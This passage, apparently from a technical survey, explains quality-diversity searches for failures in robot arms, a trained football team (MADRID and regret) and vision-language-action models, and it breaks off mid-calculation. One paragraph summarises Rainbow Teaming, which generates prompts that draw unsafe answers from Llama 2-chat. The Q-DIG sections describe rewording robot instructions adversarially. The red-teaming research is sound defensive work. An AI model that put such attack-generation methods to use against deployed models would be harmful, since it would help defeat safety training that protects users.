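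### Why random scenarios are so alike

Random sampling made every bottle position equally likely, which made some distances between the bottles more likely than others. Suppose the area in front of the arm is divided into a four-by-four grid of 16 equal patches. The bottles are almost as far apart as possible only when they stand in opposite corner patches. The first bottle lands in a corner patch with a probability of 4/16, and the second lands in the opposite corner with a probability of 1/16, so this happens in only 1 of 64 scenarios. Many more pairs of patches give a middling distance.

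Two bottles placed at random in the 25 by 20 centimetre area are about 12 centimetres apart on average, and nearly four-fifths of pairs are between 5 and 20 centimetres apart. Only about 0.6% are more than 25.6 centimetres apart, which is the top fifth of the range. A run of 10,000 random scenarios would therefore include about 60 such pairs to fill the 500 cells for that part of the range in the archive for distance and variation.

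The effect is much stronger for human variation, because an operator counts as accurate only if all five shifts are small. About one random scenario in 19,000 has a variation below 1 centimetre, so a run of 10,000 random scenarios would more likely than not include no operator that accurate.

MAP-Elites avoids much of this problem because when it finds a scenario with an unusually accurate operator, it can alter that scenario slightly and sometimes get an even more accurate operator.

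### Stopping at the wrong bottle

Fontaine and Nikolaidis replayed elites from different parts of the archives to find out why the arm had run out of time. They had expected some of the failures. If the operator's path strayed towards the wrong bottle, the program treated this as evidence that the operator wanted that bottle and moved the arm to it.

The researchers did not expect the arm to fail when the operator was nearly perfect. In these scenarios, one bottle stood closely behind the other, as seen from the robot, and the operator wanted the one at the back. The arm moved to the front bottle and stopped there, although the operator kept steering towards the back one.

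The published code showed two causes. The first was the cost function, which also determines how the program guesses the goal. At distance d from an object, each step costs

c(d) = α if d > δ, and c(d) = (α/δ) · d if d ≤ δ,

where δ is a fixed threshold. Javdani and colleagues had chosen this function because people move quickly when far from an object and slow down near it to line up the hand.

The program models the probability that a person will make a movement as falling exponentially with the movement's cost. When the hand is near one object, the cost for that object is lower than for the others, so the program raises its estimate of the probability that the person wants it.

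This example uses invented values of α = 1 and δ = 10 centimetres. The hand is 2 centimetres from the front bottle and 12 from the back one, so a step has a cost of 0.2 if the front bottle is the goal and 1 if the back one is. If the operator's command barely moves the hand, each step multiplies the odds in favour of the front bottle by e^0.8, or about 2.2. The program updates 50 times a second, so five such steps would take a tenth of a second and turn even odds into about 55 to 1.

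The second cause was that the simulated operator pushed only weakly when the hand was close to a waypoint. The arm's movement is the sum of the program's command and the operator's, so the program's high-confidence command towards the front bottle can cancel out a weak push towards the back one. The hand then stays next to the wrong bottle.

When Fontaine and Nikolaidis removed the linear part of the cost function, the arm reached the right bottle both in this scenario and in one with a noisy operator. This supports their explanation and shows that the arm could have succeeded in both scenarios, much as a completed run shows that a level is playable.

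The linear part was meant to help line up the hand, so removing it might make that harder. Fontaine and Nikolaidis therefore suggest making δ proportional to the distance between the objects. Other options are to penalise movements that make the program very confident about one object, or to allow for the operator changing their mind. They leave open how people would respond to more cautious help.

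The failure is less severe than a timeout suggests. When the simulated operator pushed at full strength towards the back bottle, the arm came free, so a real person could always reach the bottle eventually. But they would have to work against the arm, as some people in the 2015 study did.

To rule out an error in the simulator, the researchers reproduced some of the generated scenarios on a real arm with a real joystick. This shows that the failures can occur with a physical robot, but not how often people would steer in a way that causes them. As a next step, Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest arranging objects as they were in the failures and watching what participants do.

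None of the three measures directly described the cause. Two bottles 8 centimetres apart can stand side by side or in line, and both arrangements fall in the same range of distances. Fontaine and Nikolaidis recommend adding a measure of how closely the objects line up, then running the search again. Until someone does, the number of cells with failures is a poor guide to the number of faults, because one cause can produce failures in many cells.

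### Averaging two safe paths

Fontaine and Nikolaidis also used the archives to compare hindsight optimisation with linear blending, a simpler method that takes a weighted average of the robot's command and the operator's. In this test the weights were 0.6 for the robot and 0.4 for the operator. There was only one bottle to grasp, so the program could not choose the wrong one, but an obstacle stood between the bottle and the arm.

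Suppose the robot steers left around the obstacle at a sideways speed of 1, while the operator steers right at the same speed. Both paths are safe, but the blended sideways speed is only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to the left, so the arm may drive almost straight into the obstacle. A theoretical analysis had predicted this problem, and the search found such collisions even with nearly perfect operators.

Each method had one run of 20,000 scenarios. A third measure recorded whether the arm hit the obstacle, so half the archive was reserved for collisions. Linear blending filled 69% of the archive and hindsight optimisation filled 47%. The lower figure is better here because the half for collisions stayed almost empty. Hindsight optimisation was also faster when there was no collision, averaging 6.70 seconds compared with 7.95 for linear blending.

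The few collisions under hindsight optimisation happened because the simulator sometimes sent commands late. The method showed a more genuine weakness when the bottle was exactly behind the obstacle, where the arm sometimes alternated between reaching for the bottle and backing away until time ran out.

### Predicting outcomes before simulating them

A joystick scenario takes at most a few seconds, so a search can simulate thousands of them. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) tested a longer task, in which a robot arm shares a table with a person and one scenario can take a couple of minutes to evaluate. They trained neural networks to predict the outcome, so that the search could try many scenarios without simulating them.

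The person and the robot process three packages. The person labels each package and the robot stamps it, in any order, but they cannot work on the same package at once. The robot guesses which package the person is heading for and goes to a different one. Six numbers give the packages' positions, and the objective is the time until all three are finished, up to 100 seconds.

The method consists of an inner loop that uses only predictions and an outer loop that uses the simulator.

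1. A QD algorithm fills a temporary archive with scenarios that the networks predict to be slow and varied.
2. The program selects some of these scenarios and repairs them.
3. The simulator runs the repaired scenarios and records their actual times and measures.
4. The results go into the permanent archive and into the training data.
5. The networks train on the enlarged data, the program empties the temporary archive, and the process starts again.

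One network first maps which parts of the table it predicts the robot and the person will occupy. A second network uses these maps to predict the completion time and the measures. If the networks wrongly predict that a scenario will be slow, the search tends to select that scenario, and the networks learn from the simulated result.

Repair works as it did for the kitchens, but with continuous positions instead of tiles. A solver moves the packages as little as possible until each lies within reach and none overlap. The search could place packages far outside the table, and the solver would bring them back only as far as the edge, so at first the middle of the table went largely untested. Bhatt and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the objective based on how far the solver moved the packages. Without this penalty, none of the searches that used predictions could finish, because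 they moved toward extreme positions where the predictions were badly wrong.

They compared two versions of their method, SAS and DSAS. DSAS also calculates how slightly changing each of the scenario's numbers would affect the predictions, and uses this to steer the search. Both build on CMA-MAE, a successor to CMA-ME that is better suited to finding failures.

As Nikolaidis explains, scenarios that run out of time all have the same objective value, so CMA-ME has nothing to guide it once it has filled the cells around them. In CMA-MAE, each cell has a threshold that rises gradually, and improvement is measured from that threshold. If five scenarios in a row fall in the same cell and score 100, CMA-ME counts improvements of 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0. CMA-MAE, with its threshold set to move halfway to the new score each time, counts 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25. It therefore stays a little longer in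 a promising region before moving to cells it has visited less often.

The comparison covered the joystick task and two archives for the package task. One archive used the smallest distance between packages and the highest probability the robot gave to a wrong guess. The other used the length of the robot's path and the time spent waiting. The table gives QD-scores after 10,000 simulated scenarios, averaged over five runs for SAS and DSAS and ten for the others.

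| Algorithm | Joystick | Packages, distance and wrong guess | Packages, path and waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSAS | 21,400 | 106,875 | 19,262 |
| SAS | 21,043 | 112,962 | 18,734 |
| CMA-MAE | 17,972 | 87,400 | 15,612 |
| MAP-Elites | 11,758 | 67,731 | 18,435 |
| Random sampling | 9,647 | 62,377 | 13,856 |

Each of the joystick archive's 2,500 cells can score at most 10, the time limit in seconds, so the highest possible total is 25,000. DSAS reached about 86% of that and MAP-Elites 47%. In the last archive, however, neither version of DSAS was significantly better than MAP-Elites, which can easily vary the length of the robot's path by moving the packages slightly.

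The predictions did not need to be very accurate, because the permanent archive uses only results from the simulator. Only 2 to 4% put a scenario in exactly the right cell, and the predicted time for the package task was off by more than three seconds on average, but they were good enough to propose varied scenarios. The networks also take time to train and run. They saved time overall on the package task, but on the joystick task the search with networks took longer to match the simpler algorithms, because those simulations were already fast.

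In the archives made with MAP-Elites, the joystick-controlled arm did well when the operator was accurate and the bottles were far apart. The better search methods, SAS and DSAS, found failures under those conditions too. Nikolaidis reads a later archive as showing no timeouts once the objects are more than a certain distance apart. That may be right, but the MAP-Elites archives show how easily a search can miss failures in a region that looks safe.

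### Delays at a shared table

Bhatt and colleagues re-enacted four package scenarios with a real arm and a person who copied the simulated movements. In one, the arm headed for the same package as the person because the robot moves according to a weighted average of several choices. For each package the person might be going to, it chooses the nearest other package it has not yet stamped.

Suppose the robot has already stamped package 3 and is closer to package 2 than to package 1. To use invented figures, say the program estimates a 30% chance that the person is going to package 1, 40% for package 2 and 30% for package 3. If the person is going to package 1 or 3, the robot's best choice is package 2, so package 2 gets a combined weight of 60%. The robot therefore heads for package 2, even though it is also the person's most likely goal. In the re-enacted scenario, the program identified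 the person's goal so late that the arm had to go all the way back to package 1.

Another delay came from the arm's path, not from wrong guesses. The robot never gave a wrong package a probability above 0.3, but moving straight between two parts of the table brought the arm close to its joint limits or to hitting itself, so it had to stop and plan a new route. Bhatt and colleagues could look for such a case because they had used wrong guesses as a measure, which made the archive keep slow scenarios with good guesses as well as those with bad ones.

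In a third scenario, the robot assigned a probability of 0.9 to a wrong package, but this had little effect on the completion time. The arm slowed, then continued to the package it had been heading for.

In the fourth, the person went to packages 1, 2 and 3 in that order, while the robot went to 2, then 1, then 3. Both needed package 3 last, so one had to wait. The robot could have avoided this by going to package 3 second and package 1 last, though it might have had to travel further. Its rule was to go to the nearest available package, regardless of which packages would be left afterwards.

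These examples show definite weaknesses, but the objective does not separate the robot's mistakes from layouts that would be slow for any robot. The kitchen study corrected for this by subtracting the result of a reference robot. In this study, the researchers had to replay each scenario and work out the cause, and they list the lack of automatic explanations as a limitation.

Bhatt and colleagues also did not test how people would behave if left to act freely. Because the failures were rare, they expected that such a study would need a very large number of participants, and it would have to protect them from unexpected movements of the arm. In a further experiment, they let the search vary the simulated person's speed and rationality as well as the packages. The failures fell into broadly the same categories, probably because the researchers had ruled out unrealistically slow or irrational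 people.

Some early failures turned out to come from small errors in the file that described the robot's shape, which kept the simulated arm from reaching certain positions that the real arm could reach. The search found these positions because the simulated robot did badly there, and the researchers corrected the file. The objects in both studies were simple and all of one type. By contrast, *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026), which cites the work of Bhatt and colleagues, generates environments for robots that act on camera images and language instructions.

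## Football situations in which a trained team makes mistakes

Bhatt and colleagues had to replay their slow package scenarios to find out whether the robot or the layout was to blame. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) builds this check into the search. Its method, MADRID, looks for positions in a football game from which a trained team does worse than another, usually weaker, team would in its place. The team under test stays fixed, and the search changes only where the players and the ball start.

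### The team under test

The team, TiZero, plays 11-against-11 matches in the simulator Google Research Football. Lin, Huang and colleagues (*TiZero*, 2023) trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. All ten outfield players use the same neural network, but each chooses its own actions, such as sprinting, passing or shooting. A simple hand-written program controls the goalkeeper.

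An untrained team scores too rarely to learn from its goals, so TiZero's training started with the players close to the opponents' goal and moved through ten levels of difficulty to the full game. TiZero then played against a growing pool of its own earlier copies, playing more often against the ones it had trouble beating. Training took 45 days on 800 processors and two graphics cards.

In the evaluation by Lin and colleagues, TiZero won 85% of its matches and lost 6.5%, while the strongest earlier system, TiKick, won 54.3%. Lin and colleagues also show TiZero setting an offside trap, in which defenders line up high on the pitch so that an attacker behind them cannot legally receive a pass. But a team can win most of its matches and still play badly in rare situations.

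### An archive of starting positions

MADRID describes a situation with 42 numbers, two coordinates for each of the 20 outfield players and two for the ball. The outfield players can start almost anywhere, while the goalkeepers stay near their goals. A trial lasts 128 time steps, about 13 seconds of a five-minute match, and ends early if either team scores.

The archive uses the ball's two coordinates as measures, dividing the pitch into 160 cells. Its third dimension is the reference agent, the other team in the comparison. Samvelyan and colleagues used 51 reference agents: 48 copies of TiZero saved at different points in its training, and the simulator's own easy, medium and hard computer players, or bots. The archive therefore has 160 × 51 = 8,160 cells.

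The search begins with random situations and then follows the MAP-Elites loop. It alters a stored situation by shifting the players and the ball by small random amounts. CMA-ME, the algorithm from the Mario and *Hearthstone* studies, chooses these amounts. To score the new situation, the search plays it four times with the reference agent and four times with TiZero in its place. Because the ball moves too, a situation found in midfield can lead to a similar one near the goal.

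### Regret

The objective is regret, which uses the same subtraction as the failure search in the kitchens: the reference agent's result minus TiZero's in the same situation. Let V(A, B) be the average result for team A against team B, where a goal for A counts as 1, a goal for B as −1, and no goal as 0. With R for the reference agent and T for TiZero,

regret = V(R, T) − V(T, T).

TiZero is the opponent in both terms. In the second term, TiZero also replaces the reference agent, so it plays against itself.

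The situations in this table are invented. The last column gives the negative of TiZero's own result, which a search for failures would use if it had no reference agent.

| Situation | Reference agent's result | TiZero's result | Regret | Negative of TiZero's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own player has the ball in front of an empty goal | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Nearest teammate is offside | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
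| Opponent has the ball in front of an empty goal | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first situation, TiZero and the reference agent both score every time, so it exposes no weakness in TiZero. In the second, the reference agent scores in three games out of four and TiZero never does. In the third, both always concede. A search that rewarded failure alone would rank this third situation first, but the situation has zero regret because the reference agent does no better than TiZero. The kitchen with no pot also scores zero.

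Researchers had already used regret to choose training levels that are neither too easy nor impossible, as Samvelyan explains in his doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024). Regret filters out impossible situations, so MADRID does not need the repair step that the kitchen generator used.

The same subtraction works when the search varies partners instead of positions. A partner who refuses to cooperate can make any agent fail, so we learn little about an agent from that failure. One of the methods in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) therefore searches for partners with whom a fixed reference agent does well but the agent under test does not.

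Regret reaches its maximum of 2 when the reference agent always scores and TiZero always concedes from the same position. The highest value Samvelyan and colleagues mention is 1.75. With four games for each team, that means one of the eight games ended without a goal. In the other seven, the reference agent always scored and TiZero always conceded.

However, measured regret misses some real failures. True regret compares TiZero with the best possible team, but nobody has such a team, so the 51 reference agents stand in for it. Suppose a perfect team would score from some position 80% of the time, while TiZero and all the reference agents never score from it. The true regret is 0.8, but the measured regret is zero, the same as for a position from which no team could score.

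This could easily happen here, because 48 of the 51 reference agents came from TiZero's training. They had learned from the same rewards with the same kind of network, so they probably share many of its weaknesses. The other three were bots, and Samvelyan and colleagues found that all three consistently passed to better-placed teammates, a tactic that TiZero seemed not to have learned. A pool of only TiZero's earlier copies might not have revealed this.

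### What the search found

Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two simpler searches. One generated random situations and kept no archive. Its average regret was slightly below zero, as expected when the team under test is better overall than the reference agents. The other kept an archive but filled it with new random situations instead of altering stored ones. It did about as well as MADRID at first, then fell behind, which shows that it helps to build on situations that already cause the team trouble.

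A MADRID run of 5,000 rounds took about eight and a half days on one graphics card and ten processors. Reference agents did better than TiZero in about 90% of the situations the run found. They scored in about 70% of their games, and most of the other games ended without a goal. These figures don't estimate how often TiZero fails in ordinary matches, because the search picked these situations for their high regret.

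High-regret situations occurred across the pitch, though regret tended to be highest near the goal the reference agent was attacking. Late-training copies of TiZero revealed larger shortfalls than early ones, and the bots were comparable to mid-training ones. This makes sense, because a better reference agent comes closer to the best possible result. But Lin and colleagues report that TiZero's rating levelled off towards the end of training, so the latest copies may not have been noticeably weaker than the team under test.

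### Eleven kinds of mistake

Samvelyan and colleagues then watched the situations with the highest regret and described 11 kinds of mistake.

| Kind of mistake | What TiZero did | What the reference agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Offside | Passed to a teammate who was clearly offside | Ran at the goal and scored |
| Own goal | Shot into its own goal | Counterattacked and often scored |
| Slow opponent | Tried to block a slow-moving attacker instead of tackling | Walked past three defenders and scored |
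| Shooting angle | Shot from a narrow angle | Moved to a better position first |
| Passing | Ran on and shot at the goalkeeper | Passed to a better-placed teammate, who scored |
| Shooting at a sprint | Kept sprinting while shooting, and missed easy chances | Stopped sprinting before shooting |
| Aimless running | Ran back and forth with the ball | Attacked the goal |
| Defending | Gave an attacker room to shoot | Closed the attacker down |
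| Team movement | Ran back as a team, leaving one attacker alone | Moved the attacker to a better position and scored |
| Hesitation | Waited until the goalkeeper or a defender took the ball | Shot at once |
| Loose ball | Turned away from a ball it could have reached | Reached it before the goalkeeper and scored |

Some of these 11 mistakes probably share a cause. TiZero's players sprint all the time, which explains why they shoot at a sprint. According to Samvelyan and colleagues, it also makes them weak against slow opponents. The archive's measures recorded only where the ball started, so somebody had to watch the replays to sort the mistakes by cause, as with the joystick-controlled arm.

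The own goals are the easiest to judge because shooting into your own net is a mistake regardless of what another team would have done. The offside passes are harder to interpret. A player in the opponents' half is offside when closer to the opponents' goal line than both the ball and the second-last opponent, and a pass to that player gives the opponents a free kick. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that TiZero lacks a deep understanding of the rules.

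TiZero probably handles offside in familiar positions but fails to apply the same skill in strange ones. Its network receives a signal that marks teammates who may be offside, and Lin and colleagues show one of its forwards timing a run to stay onside. MADRID, however, can start a trial with a teammate already far beyond the defenders, which may rarely happen to a team that times its runs well. Failing in such positions is still a fault for someone who wants a reliable team, but practice in them might correct it.

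### When a weaker team does better

A bot that loses most of its matches can still help identify mistakes by a team that wins 85% of its own, because the reference agent only has to show that a better result was possible from one position. If the bot scores from a position where the stronger team fails to, the chance was there and evidently did not require great skill.

The comparison with the 48 earlier copies of TiZero is also fairer than the one in the kitchen study, where the reference robot had extra information. The copies have the same inputs and the same choice of actions as TiZero. They also share its disadvantage, because the network normally uses a memory of earlier play, and that memory is empty when a trial starts in the middle of an attack. An unfamiliar start therefore cannot by itself explain why an earlier copy did better. The bots are less comparable because the hard bot,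 according to Lin and colleagues, controls the game engine directly.

Luck is a more serious problem. Suppose TiZero and a reference agent each score from some position in half of their games, and neither side scores in the rest. The true regret is zero, but over four games each, the reference agent has a 14% chance (37 in 256) of scoring at least two more goals than TiZero, which gives a measured regret of 0.5 or higher. The search tries many situations and keeps the highest result in each cell, so lucky results tend to accumulate in the archive. The *Hanabi* program guarded against this by replaying an elite before each comparison, but Samvelyan and colleagues do not describe such a step.

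Subtracting the reference agent's result removes one kind of variation and can add another. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), which uses regret to train motion planners, gives the variance of regret across scenes as

Var(regret) = Var(T) + Var(R) − 2 · Cov(T, R),

where T and R now stand for the results of the planner in training and the reference planner. Suppose each result has a variance of 4, mainly because some scenes are harder than others, and their covariance is 3. The variance of regret is then 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, half that of either result, because difficulty that affects both planners cancels out. Luck in separate football games has no such covariance, so the luck of both teams adds up. More games per situation would help, at least for the situations that an engineer plans to act on.

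Another problem is that the reference agent always plays against TiZero, so it may succeed only because of a quirk in TiZero's defence. Samvelyan and colleagues mention an extreme case from the board game Go. Programs trained to beat KataGo, the leading Go program, won more than 97% of their games against it, even though amateurs could easily beat those programs. Their wins revealed a weakness in KataGo, but copying their moves would not make anyone a better Go player.

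The same question applies to the slow attacker in the table. The reference agent walked past three TiZero defenders and scored, and TiZero did worse from the same position. By the definition of regret, TiZero's mistake was attacking too fast. Samvelyan and colleagues instead blame its defence for not tackling. Their reading is more useful, since walking with the ball would probably fail against a team that tackles. Regret alone cannot distinguish the two explanations because TiZero plays on both sides, but repeating the trial against a different opponent would help.

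Because of the time limit, a team that keeps the ball for 13 seconds and scores a little later gets the same result as one that achieves nothing, so regret favours reference agents that attack quickly. This could make patient play look like a mistake, although a player who waits until the goalkeeper takes the ball has still made one.

With these reservations, a weaker agent's success is good evidence of a flaw in the trained team when it repeats over many games and the replay shows an error that would also matter against other opponents. The own goals and offside passes are errors of this kind. A modest shortfall over four games, with no visible error, should only be a reason to look more closely.

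Samvelyan and colleagues suggested training TiZero further on the situations they had found, but left this to future work. It would have been a useful test of whether the mistakes were easy to correct and whether new ones replaced them.

### The same archive for prompts

In his thesis, Samvelyan applies the archive idea to large language models and includes such a retraining test. The method, Rainbow Teaming, fills a grid with prompts meant to draw unsafe answers, using ten categories of risk and ten styles of attack as measures. One language model rewrites a stored prompt to suit another cell, and a judge model keeps whichever prompt leads to the more unsafe answer. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 prompts drew unsafe answers from Llama 2-chat 7B, a model from 2023. Training that model on 1,200 of the generated prompts, paired with safe refusals, cut the success rate on 300 others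 from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search against the retrained model still reached 39%. Rainbow Teaming has no reference agent, but it hardly needs one to rule out hopeless cases, because a model can always refuse. The categories are fixed in advance, so the search has no cell for a kind of harm that nobody listed. Meta used the method on its Llama 3 models, and *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) names two later methods of the same kind, Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming and RainbowPlus. It also points out that these methods, like MADRID, search only for attacks, while the system under attack stays the same.

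## Robot policies that follow spoken or written instructions

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into robot movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on recorded robot demonstrations.

Researchers hoped that robots trained to follow instructions would understand a request however a person phrased it, but small changes in wording can still make them fail. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, tested π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action (VLA) model, in simulation. The model turned on a stove in every attempt when the instruction was "switch on the stove", but in only 2% of attempts when it was "switch on the hot plate".

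In 2026, Nikolaidis, who had worked on the joystick-controlled arm, and his colleagues at the University of Southern California produced two QD searches for failures of this kind. Q-DIG varies only the instruction, and Q-DEG varies only the scene. In both studies they also retrained the policy, the learned program that controls the robot, on what the search found.

### Accurate instructions that still fail

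Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies*, introduced Q-DIG, which sorts prompts by style of attack, an idea they took from Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*. Q-DIG also uses a picture of the scene in its search, because a robot's instruction has to match what is on the table.

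The archive for each task has only eight cells, one for each style of instruction: step-by-step phrasing, uncommon vocabulary, a tone suited to a human listener, vague adverbs, needless detail about how to do the task, wordiness, slang, and references to senses the robot may lack. Five styles came from earlier work, and the researchers added three after looking at instructions that had caused failures.

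Each round has four steps.

1. The program picks a stored instruction from the archive.
2. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, looks at the picture and rewrites the instruction in a chosen style. It writes five batches of ten, and the program keeps the batch whose sentences differ most from one another.
3. The robot attempts the task several times with each new instruction.
4. GPT-4o judges which style each instruction actually has, and the instruction competes for that cell as in MAP-Elites.

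The objective is not the failure rate. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the score is

J = p · (1 − p).

This measure is highest when the robot succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Srikanth and colleagues chose it because an instruction that always fails may be unrealistic or no longer describe the task. Occasional success is some evidence that the policy can still interpret the instruction.

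However, the formula gives the same score to an instruction that fails 20% of the time and one that fails 80% of the time. In one archive, for putting a bowl on a cabinet, the lowest of the eight scores was 0.64 after rescaling to a range of 0 to 1. That means the robot succeeded in either 20% or 80% of its attempts with that instruction, a large difference to anyone deciding whether to use the robot.

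The researchers compared Q-DIG with two other generators. "Rephrase" prompts a language model for new wordings. Embodied Red Teaming (ERT), which *Red Teaming Language-Conditioned Robot Models via Vision Language Models* introduced, also uses the scene and earlier failures to generate instructions, but does not aim for particular styles. The tests used ten tasks from LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks, and five from SimplerEnv, which simulates existing setups for testing real robots.

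On the LIBERO tasks, Q-DIG filled 97% of the cells on average, compared with 36% for Rephrase and 33% for ERT. This is not very surprising, since only Q-DIG had the list of styles, and the model that wrote its instructions also judged them. The three sets of instructions were about equally varied by a standard measure of word overlap, but Q-DIG's were more varied by a measure of meaning.

Forty people also ranked one instruction from each generator by how human it sounded. Q-DIG had the best average rank at 1.67, followed by Rephrase at 2.10 and ERT at 2.24. When participants instead rated each instruction on a seven-point scale, Q-DIG scored about a point higher than ERT but not significantly higher than Rephrase.

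### Teaching the policy new wordings

Retraining on these instructions requires no new demonstrations because the correct movements stay the same. Srikanth and colleagues had 50 demonstrations of each task, all paired with the original instruction. They divided these among the original and eight generated instructions, so each wording got five or six demonstrations, and retrained the policy. They kept two other generated instructions per task for testing.

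They did this with three VLAs: π0.5, Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, and OpenVLA-OFT, a version of an open-source model. The table gives success rates on the LIBERO tasks. The last four columns show averages over the original instruction and the unseen instructions from all three generators.

| Model | Original instruction, before and after Q-DIG | Unseen Q-DIG instructions, before and after Q-DIG | All, before | All, after Rephrase | All, after ERT | All, after Q-DIG |
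|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.4%, 93.8% | 63.9%, 88.9% | 76.9% | 55.8% | 87.3% | 82.1% |
| π0.5 | 96.8%, 96.4% | 67.5%, 73.4% | 76.8% | 82.6% | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.0%, 64.8% | 33.7%, 55.1% | 33.9% | 42.5% | 36.8% | 49.4% |

Training on Q-DIG's instructions improved all three models overall, but Q-DIG was clearly the best source of instructions only for GR00T N1.6, which also became noticeably worse at following the original instruction. For π0.5, the choice of generator made almost no difference. On the SimplerEnv tasks, where the researchers tested only OpenVLA-OFT, plain rephrasing did best, raising success on unseen instructions from 37.0% to 60.5%, compared with 52.2% for Q-DIG. Q-DIG did better than rephrasing only after the researchers excluded a drawer task on which the original policy did poorly. These results are good evidence that training on varied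 wordings helps, but weaker evidence that finding those wordings requires a QD search.

Srikanth and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT on a real arm that had to push a Coke can, using instructions found by a search in simulation. The project's web page, *Red Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, gives the wording of the instructions.

| Instruction | Simulation | Real arm | Real arm after retraining |
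|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10/10 | 9/10 | – |
| "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container" | 4/10 | 0/10 | 7/10 |
| Find the can, reach for it, touch it, then push it gently | 7/10 | 8/10 | 9/10 |
| A long-winded, polite request to move the "coca cola beverage container" | 4/10 | 5/10 | – |
| Go to the can, touch it, push it, then pull back the arm | 10/10 | 10/10 | – |

The two retested instructions were not in the training set. The improvement from 0 to 7 out of 10 is too large to attribute to chance, but the one from 8 to 9 could easily be chance. The first generated instruction also shows a risk of aiming for a success rate of one half. It was close to the ideal score in simulation but failed every time on the real arm.

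Training on more wordings doesn't remove the problem. Watts and Cui studied a version of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, that its developers had already trained on rephrased instructions. The model put an eggplant on a sponge in 69% of attempts when the instruction described the eggplant as purple, and in 8% when it left out the colour. On another task, adding "purple" lowered the success rate by 30 percentage points.

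Other single-word changes also affected success. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered π0.5's success by 56 points on one task, and changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised π0's by 44 points. Q-DIG's eight styles don't describe such differences well, because "dish" is neither rare nor wordy nor slang. One noun might cause failures in both the "uncommon vocabulary" cell and the neighbouring "slang" cell, much as one fault in the joystick-controlled arm could fill many cells with failures.

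Watts and Cui changed the instructions rather than the policy. They tried many wordings of some training tasks, had a language model turn the results into 10 to 20 rules, and used these to rewrite each new request before the robot started. One rule, for example, is to keep "coke" and not use "cola" or "soda". On twelve tasks not used to derive the rules, success with difficult and natural wordings rose by 16 to 27% compared with the policy alone. This may be more practical than retraining for someone who can't change the policy, but it only helps when wording is the problem.

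### Changing the scene

Moving a bowl, a lamp or the camera can also make a vision-language-action (VLA) model fail. *Eva-VLA* (2025) varied the orientation of objects, the lighting and the position of distracting patches. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, introduced Q-DEG in October 2026 to find scenes that are difficult in different ways.

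Q-DEG describes a scene with 25 numbers. Six give the camera's position and angle, three give the lamp's position, three give the colour of the table background, and three give the colour of reflected highlights. The remaining ten are enough for the positions of five objects on the table.

Moving objects can make an instruction impossible to follow, for example if the robot has to pick up the bowl next to the plate and the search moves that bowl to the far side of the table. Q-DEG therefore repairs the layout, as the kitchen generator did, until the bowl is close enough to the plate, and penalises large repairs, as the package search did.

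Repair keeps the instruction true but can't ensure that the policy uses it. Srikanth and colleagues tried LIBERO-Spatial, a set of ten tasks in which the robot picks up an object from different arrangements, but decided against using it for Q-DIG because each task had its own starting layout, so the policies could identify the task from the picture without using the words. Zhao and colleagues used the same ten tasks for Q-DEG. Some of the failures they found may therefore come from a policy that has memorised where to reach, rather than one that misinterprets "next to the plate".

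### Sorting scenes by the policy's first impression

Q-DEG takes its measures from the policy's neural network, whereas in the earlier searches a person had to choose measures such as the distance between two bottles. At the start of each attempt, the program records the activity of the last layer before the network chooses a movement. Zhao and colleagues call this activity the policy's "first impression" of the scene. If two scenes produce very different activity, the search treats them as different kinds of scene.

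This gives between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers, depending on the model, which is too many for a grid. Zhao and colleagues reduced them to two with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They fitted it to 32 sample scenes per task and divided each of the two resulting dimensions into 100 ranges, which makes 10,000 cells.

The two dimensions capture about half of the variance in the activity. Scenes that differ only in the other half can share a cell, and the search isn't rewarded for finding both. For example, a dim scene and a bright one might share a cell even if the policy fails in them for different reasons. The dimensions also have no names. A cell labelled "bottles less than 5 centimetres apart" could give an engineer an idea of what to investigate, but with this archive the engineer has to look at the scenes in a cell and guess what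 they have in common.

Q-DEG doesn't depend on anyone predicting what will confuse the policy. Zhao and colleagues measured how varied its scenes were with DINOv2, a separate image-recognition network that the search had not used. This is a fairer test than counting filled cells in Q-DEG's own grid. By this measure, Q-DEG's scenes were more varied than those from random changes to the default scenes or from CMA-ES, an ordinary optimiser that searched only for failures.

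The grid is also very large for the number of scenes. In simulation, each search had a budget of 3,200 attempts, or four attempts at each of 800 scenes, so it could fill at most 8% of the cells. Zhao and colleagues used CMA-MAE, the algorithm whose gradually rising thresholds had helped in the package task. Because each scene gets only four attempts, many scenes have the same failure rate, and the thresholds help separate them.

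### Four failures score zero

The objective is the share of the four attempts that fail, except that a scene scores zero if all four fail. The highest possible score is therefore 0.75, for three failures and one success.

With so few attempts, this gate also rejects many scenes that the policy can sometimes manage. Suppose the policy's true success rate in a scene is 10%. Each attempt fails with a probability of 0.9, so all four fail with a probability of

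0.9⁴ = 0.6561,

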